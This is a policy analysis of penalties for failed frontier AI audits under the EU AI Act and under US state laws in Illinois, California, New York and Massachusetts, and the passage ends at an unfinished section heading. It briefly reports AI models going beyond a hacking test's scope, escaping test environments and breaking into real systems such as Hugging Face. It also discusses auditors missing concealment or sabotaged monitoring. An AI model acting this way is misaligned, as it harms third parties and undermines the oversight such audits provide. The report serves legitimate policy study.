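# Consequences for Failed Audits in Mandatory Frontier AI Regimes

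## What is a frontier AI audit, and what can follow from its findings?

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of a company that builds the most capable AI models. The auditors study the company's confidential records and systems, then report on how well it manages the dangers its models pose. Those dangers include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act against the wishes of the people running them.

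Until recently, these audits happened only when a developer agreed to one. Lawmakers have begun to make them compulsory. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed private assessor. Making audits compulsory raises the question of what should happen when the auditor finds something wrong, which voluntary audits can leave open.

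### Developers, auditors and money

The companies under audit are frontier developers. Laws usually define these as companies that train models using more than a threshold amount of computing power, and place heavier duties on those with large revenue or spending. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose defining frontier AI by capability instead, so that it includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They argue that capability tracks risk more closely, but concede that thresholds of computing power or revenue are easier to administer.

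They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer. The flagship product may have good safeguards while a more dangerous internal model has few, or while thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded server. This also matters when choosing consequences, since an order to withdraw one model would not secure the server.

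*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could do the work: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation organisations, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. The Big Four scored well on everything except knowledge of AI. The evaluation organisations knew the models but had never conducted a compliance review. For a developer that wants more than the minimum, the paper suggests hiring both a Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation.

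Brundage and colleagues estimated that there were only a few hundred full-time specialists worldwide in late 2025, when most evaluators still had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. Access has since improved in some cases. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its results. However, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

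Philanthropies and the developers themselves fund this work. Brundage and colleagues warn that when a developer pays, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please it. They would forbid any payment that depends on the result, but they doubt this is enough. Insurers could pay instead, a regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these options yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

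### Three kinds of outside scrutiny

People use "audit" loosely for three activities that answer different questions.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It set the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, leaving internet access on, with the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. This is a serious finding about the model, but it does not show that the developer broke a promise.

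A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published document in which it explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. (US laws define catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.) Homewood and colleagues describe how an auditor might do this. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep the written safety argument for a model accurate after release. The developer turns that promise into specific measures, such as naming two people to monitor the argument and reviewing threats every quarter. The auditor then samples these measures and records which ones exist in practice. The method works poorly for vague promises, such as a commitment that the developer "may" consult outside experts, because they are almost impossible to break.

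The nearest thing to a public compliance finding is in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This was a review of a risk report rather than a formal audit, and crossing a threshold would be a breach only if the developer then failed to do what its framework prescribes.

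An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the developer promised. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made such an assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They nonetheless called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", that is, models pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that published frameworks across the industry have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

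A developer that fully complies with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit and still fail an adequacy assessment. It can also break a strict framework without putting anyone in danger. A compliance auditor has a written text to measure against, but an adequacy assessor relies much more on expert judgement, which makes an adequacy finding easier for a developer to contest and harder for a regulator to base a penalty on.

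### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks. Because audits differ so much in depth, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how far a sceptical outsider can rely on an audit's conclusion.

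| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
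| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the models' inner workings, sample logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Collusion between several parties; sabotaged monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
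| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

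The levels matter for penalties because auditors need deeper access to rule out dangerous behaviour than to demonstrate it. Three weeks of outside testing that finds no dangerous behaviour is weak evidence that there is none. A recorded instance is strong evidence however short the test, because people can believe it without trusting the developer. A regulator could therefore act confidently on some AAL-1 findings, but should be slow to treat a clean AAL-1 report as a defence.

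Brundage and colleagues say much less about what should follow a poor result. They say a safe industry needs standards, incentives to meet them, and evidence that companies do. Audits supply the evidence, and fines, lawsuits, insurance premiums and government purchasing can supply the incentives, but they do not match specific penalties to findings.

The paper does build some responses into the audit process. The developer may fix problems before the auditor publishes, so the published report may be more favorable than the auditor's first draft. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A certificate should lapse or be downgraded when the model or its safeguards change materially. The paper also proposes an oversight body that could fine bad auditors or revoke their accreditation, but these sanctions would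 not apply to developers.

Homewood and colleagues address the question more directly, though they write about voluntary reviews. A developer that fails one could carry on as before, or it could delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies either in key areas or in every area. Even the paper's most demanding package requires compliance only in key areas before those actions go ahead. The developer would choose those areas itself, and could limit its response to the findings it agrees with. That may be reasonable for a company trying out its first review, but in a mandatory regime someone other than the developer has to make the choice.

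### Five classes of finding

What can go wrong falls into five classes:

- No audit took place. The developer missed the deadline, or hired nobody with the required qualifications.
- The developer refused access or misled the auditor.
- The developer broke its own framework.
- The framework is inadequate, even if the developer follows it to the letter.
- The danger is imminent. There is strong evidence that a model may soon cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone is at fault.

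An incomplete record is not proof of deceit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The search found three cases but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling records for METR. An auditor who received only the first set would have had a false picture because of the company's mistake. The episode also shows that preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems before an auditor sees any records.

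Limits on publication also differ from refusal of access. Anthropic showed METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. In such a case, the auditor has the information it needs, but the public has to take the conclusion partly on trust.

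### Skipping an audit and failing one

A penalty for not having an audit enforces a procedure, so a regulator only has to check whether a qualified auditor did the audit on time. A consequence for a bad result requires someone to decide whether the auditor was right, how serious the problem is and whether the developer has since fixed it. Auditors do make mistakes, and Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers may pass a company that is breaking its framework or fail one that is following it.

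A law can penalize skipping an audit without penalizing a bad finding, or the reverse, and either penalty alone creates a poor incentive. Suppose skipping the audit costs $1 million and a bad finding costs $50 million. Ignoring the price of the audit, any developer that puts its chance of a bad finding above 2% saves money by skipping, so the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to skip. If the law penalizes only skipping, every developer will hold an audit, but none will have a legal reason to act on the report. An adverse inference deals with the incentive to skip, because it treats a refusal as though the auditor had found what the developer may be hiding. Giving developers a legal reason to act on the report requires a consequence for the finding itself.

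### Five possible consequences

A stop order is a binding order from a regulator or court to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawal of a licence or certificate removes a permission or a mark of approval, and does more harm the more the developer needs it to operate or sell. A fine scaled to revenue takes a share of the company's income, so a large developer cannot treat it as a small running cost. Personal liability makes individual executives answer for a violation, financially or otherwise. Compulsory publication lets customers, investors, insurers and the public see the findings.

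Stop orders and the withdrawal of a required licence can prevent harm directly, because they restrict what the developer may do with the model. Publishing the audit's findings can also prevent harm by warning customers and insurers, but the model stays in use unless someone acts on the warning. Fines and personal liability follow a violation, so they prevent harm only if the threat of them changes behaviour beforehand. The violation need not have hurt anyone. For example, a regulator with the right powers could fine a developer as soon as it released a model without a test its framework requires.

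## What can the EU do when a frontier model fails an evaluation?

The EU's AI Act does not require yearly audits of frontier models, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for the largest online platforms. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer does all of this itself, and the AI Act does not require it to hire anyone to check the work.

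Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 88, only the Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office.

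Outsiders can still examine a model in two ways. The AI Office can evaluate it, or the developer can hire evaluators under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary rulebook for meeting the Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model alongside their own staff. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

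A bad result from these evaluators has no automatic consequence. The Code contains no penalties, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to use its powers under the Act.

### From a warning to an evaluation

The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel, which can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. To send one under Article 90, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. A simple majority of members must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

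After an alert, the Commission may investigate but does not have to. Before investigating, it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The developer has no right under Article 90 to answer the panel before it votes on an alert. That seems tolerable, because an alert imposes nothing on the developer.

The Commission can also start without an alert, by requesting information. Under Article 91, it may ask for the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers. Before sending it, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer in a "structured dialogue", but the developer cannot insist on one. Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests, and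 more detailed ones, than signatories.

Article 92 lets the AI Office go further and evaluate the model, after consulting the Board. It needs one of two grounds:

- It wants to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert.

The AI Office must try requesting information before it evaluates a model for compliance, but it can investigate a systemic risk straight away. The article sets no pass mark and does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

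The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model. For this testing, its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do, so that the developer can't read their prompts and prepare the model for them.

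On paper, this is far more access than most outside evaluators have had. Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to grant access voluntarily. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. An absolute ban might leave few candidates. The developer can object in writing to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent.

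### Corrective action and withdrawal

Once the Commission has a bad result, it can turn to Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request that a developer:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
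- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 55, which the list omits, requires developers to test for systemic risk and reduce it. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects these duties. Read literally, however, the Act lets the Commission request better safeguards only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious concern.

If an evaluator hired under the Code finds that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, the finding could prompt the AI Office to investigate, since the Office can do so without an alert. But the Commission could not use the finding as its legal ground for requesting safeguards, because Article 92 covers only evaluations by the AI Office or by experts the Commission appoints. The Commission would have to test the model again, or at least have its own experts examine the evidence.

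Article 93 sets no condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model beyond the general requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", even though these are the harshest measures available. The Commission could therefore argue that it may request withdrawal without any evaluation. The developer would probably reply that withdrawal cannot be easier to justify than a request for safeguards, and a court might well agree. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

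The word "request" also makes it unclear whether this is a stop order. The request has legal force, since a developer that ignores it risks a fine, but Article 93 gives the Commission no means of taking the model offline itself. A company that valued a few more months of sales above the fine could keep the model running, at least until the Commission took further action.

Under the procedural rules, the Commission may order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has infringed the Act. It must issue the order before it opens proceedings for a fine.

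This power does not cover every dangerous model, because if the developer has followed the rules, there may be no infringement on which to base the order. A developer could also challenge the power in court. The Commission created it in rules adopted under provisions of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Neither Article 93 nor the Act's article on fines mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant.

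Many cases may end in a settlement. If a developer offers, during a structured dialogue, to take steps against a systemic risk, the Commission can choose to make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their conduct to avoid a formal finding that they broke the law. Settling can bring in safeguards sooner than years of litigation would, but the public may never learn whether the developer had broken the rules.

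Under the procedural rules, the Commission can reopen a case it closed on the basis of a developer's binding commitments if the developer breaks them, the agreed measures do not work, the developer supplied misleading information, or the model's risks change significantly. This power matters for models that developers update every few weeks.

### The right to be heard, and fines

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the system for checking that products on sale are safe and lawful. An authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting against it, and must state its reasons. In an urgent case, the authority can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible. A developer facing a request to withdraw its model could rely on these rights.

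Developers have stronger protection against fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a response. Under the procedural rules, the developer has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. It also receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file if they agree to keep it confidential.

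The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also have done at least one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer an information request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

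The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code or in a settlement.

The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

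A developer can thus be fined for refusing information or access even if nobody proves that its model is dangerous. Article 101 sets a single ceiling for fines on all four grounds, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for such refusals. The single ceiling partly removes the incentive to hide bad results, because the fine for obstruction can be as high as the fine for the breach it conceals.

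A developer still has some incentive to refuse access, because refusing prevents the evaluation that the Commission needs before it can request safeguards. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not provide for an adverse inference from the refusal, though the Commission could still fine the developer. It might also treat the refusal as an infringement and order interim measures, but it would then need evidence from another source of an urgent risk.

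The Commission may also lack the power to charge a developer for each day that it fails to comply. EU law often allows such charges, called periodic penalty payments. Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set the amount, but the paragraph that grants the power to penalise mentions only fines. The Commission may therefore have to open a new case if a developer pays the fine and still refuses to comply.

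### What has happened since August 2026

The powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, but did not delay these powers. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini.

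The AI Office prefers to use its formal powers sparingly. In an official FAQ, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the office asks a developer how it assesses and reduces risks, and suggests improvements. They began before August 2026, and the office expected to continue or intensify them. If they do not resolve a problem, the office may use its formal powers.

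This approach has some advantages. Developers know far more about their models than the regulator does, and may explain more in a discussion than in a reply drafted by their lawyers. The AI Office also has few people for contested cases. Its safety unit has just over 40 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But dialogues leave little public record, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the discussions have changed anything.

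The AI Office still took formal steps quickly. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

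By then the AI Office had a serious case to consider. Over the summer, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had found the first three break-ins in its test transcripts. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public.

Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

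Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories call for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

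By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January. Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph points out that it opened cases against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to them, but fined none of them in the first year.

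The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the exemption extends to testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

The Commission's argument is easier to make for a model already on the EU market than for one the developer has never released. Once a model is on the market, the developer has a continuing duty to assess its risks, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well the developer does so. The Future of Life Institute explains that a developer falls under these rules only when it places a model on the EU market, alone or as part of a product. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about a model that failed a laboratory test until the developer put it on the market.

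## What do US state audit laws punish?

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The state can penalise a developer only for failures the law lists, such as breaking its own safety framework, so a bad audit report does not bring a penalty by itself. The attorney general has to sue to collect any penalty.

The law, SB 315, passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California's and New York's laws, and that the audit is the most notable addition.

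### Who is covered, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

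The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that certain duties, including the audit, start a year later. Under the Act's text, only two of the main duties, the framework and the audit, start in 2028, and the others start when the Act takes effect.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
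| File a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
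| Send the agency summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, by default every three months | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

It is unclear whether Illinois can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework in 2027. The Act penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and this clause has no start date of its own. Large developers already publish frameworks because California requires them, so the attorney general could argue that the clause covers breaches in 2027. The developer would answer that the duty to follow a framework begins only in 2028, which seems the more natural reading.

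### What the auditor checks

The audit tests compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This is a compliance audit and does not include an adequacy assessment.

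The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

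### From a bad report to a penalty

A large developer is liable to a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires, or produces one that does not meet the requirements;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids;
- fails to have the audit done;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

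The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act creates no right for private citizens to sue. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can itself charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the list of penalties applies only to large ones.

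Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and then releases one untested. The auditor reports a material deviation. The developer must publish the report and send it to the attorney general, with redactions. If the attorney general sues and wins, the developer pays a penalty for breaking its promise, and the audit report has served as evidence or at least as a lead.

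Suppose the auditor finds that the safety team is too junior to delay a release, but the developer's framework does not promise that the team can do so. The auditor must report this weakness, but the attorney general cannot sue over it because it is not a violation. The developer also does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The Act does not let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

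The auditor and the court would also apply different tests. An auditor may conclude that a developer "substantially complied" despite minor lapses, while the penalty clause covers any failure to comply. A developer with a clean report could therefore still be sued, though an attorney general would probably hesitate to sue over a lapse the auditor thought trivial.

A bad audit report can also expose a developer to a penalty indirectly. The ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that says it follows its framework can usually rely on this exception. Once an auditor has reported that the developer does not follow the framework, repeating the claim without a good answer to the auditor becomes much riskier.

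The Act does not explain how to count violations. If a developer released ten models without a promised test, a court might find one violation, punishable by up to $1 million, or ten, punishable by as much as $28 million. This uncertainty affects the incentive to skip the audit, because skipping it costs at most $1 million the first time, which could be less than the penalties for what an auditor would find. However, a missing report would be obvious, and the ceiling for skipping the audit again the next year would be $3 million. The Act does not tell courts to draw an adverse inference from a missing audit.

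### Can a developer lower its exposure by promising less?

A developer can largely decide how demanding its own framework is. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, model weight security and the internal use of models. The Act does not say how low the thresholds must be or how good the safeguards must be. A developer that promises to consider outside testing where appropriate has described an approach, and so has one that promises to have two outside laboratories test every model before release.

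This can penalise the more careful company, because a developer that promises outside tests and misses one is liable, while a competitor that promised and ran none is not.

A developer can also remove a commitment from its framework before acting against it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model without it and explain the change three weeks later. The attorney general might respond that the published version binds the developer until a new one is published, and the law's text could support either reading.

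Several provisions limit this behaviour. A developer cannot leave out a topic, because publishing a framework that does not meet the requirements is punishable. It also cannot claim precautions that it does not take. If it weakens its framework, it must publish a justification that customers, employees and journalists can read. A developer can still legally adopt a weak framework, although these rules make the weakness visible.

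Because the maximum fines are so low, they probably give developers only a modest incentive to promise less. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that for a first violation, and it could easily lose more from a reputation for weak safety promises. Larger fines would strengthen the incentive, unless the law also set minimum standards for what a framework must contain. Illinois has not begun its audits, so there is no evidence yet of how developers will respond.

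### California and New York dropped their audits

California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, also penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

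New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The 2025 bill included third-party audits, according to a summary in the National Law Review. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Industry groups objected to the bill as a whole, calling it a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025).

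Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 text. The new text has sections on transparency, reporting, violations and disclosure statements, but none on audits. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, the same as in Illinois.

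All three states therefore punish much the same conduct. In California and New York, the attorney general has to learn of a broken promise from a whistleblower, an incident report or the developer's own publications. In Illinois, an auditor will check for broken promises every year. The audit makes a breach more likely to be discovered, but it adds no penalty if the auditor thinks the developer's safety is poor.

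### Massachusetts would ask whether the models are dangerous

The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill that would require a compliance audit like the one in Illinois and also a separate evaluation of the models themselves. These provisions are in *Text of amendment (471)* (2026), which Senator Rush offered to a large economic development bill.

A large developer would have to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would estimate how much of each catastrophic risk remains after safeguards and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It would cover released models and any internal model that is materially more capable.

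At least every 120 days, an outside evaluator would independently assess each catastrophic risk. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would also review the latest risk report and state whether it disagreed with any of the claims, including the overall level of risk. The evaluator, rather than the developer, would publish the result.

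A weaker framework would not help a developer in this evaluation, because the evaluator would judge the danger and the safeguards directly. However, the amendment attaches no penalty to a bad result, so a developer that commissioned every evaluation on time could receive alarming results and stay within the law. The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the law's requirements, for example by not commissioning an evaluation. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

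The bill may not become law. The House passed a version in July without any provisions on frontier AI, and a committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they had not agreed by early December. Both chambers must pass a common text by 5 January 2027, when the session ends, or the bill lapses. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the AI provisions in her original proposal, would also have to approve it.

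### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association, opposed an earlier House amendment that would have required only the annual audit. In a letter, they argued that no credible system of AI auditors exists, because there are no recognised certification standards, licences or oversight bodies (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). They wanted Massachusetts to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut are doing. Their warning about the burden on startups is less convincing, because the audit duty would fall only on large frontier developers.

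Their point about standards is stronger. The Senate text would have the attorney general write qualification standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system, but it allows a year for this plan, so evaluations could begin months before anyone had defined a qualified evaluator. Illinois gives developers and auditors until 2028 to prepare, but its Act requires only "demonstrated competence" and adherence to generally accepted auditing standards. It does not direct any official to write standards for AI audits.

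The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies over the evaluations every four months in Massachusetts's proposed law. Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. OpenAI wants states to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

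OpenAI also argues that the reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. The Senate text does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the work of supporting the evaluators. That work could be considerable with three or more evaluations a year.

The laws' supporters have mostly defended the decision to legislate at all. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the Massachusetts provisions, thinks that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in while supporting innovation (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).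 Neither argument addresses the trade groups' complaint about auditors. A better answer may be that few firms will train auditors until a law creates steady demand for them, though that would not make the first few audits more reliable.

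## What would the bills before Congress do with an auditor's finding?

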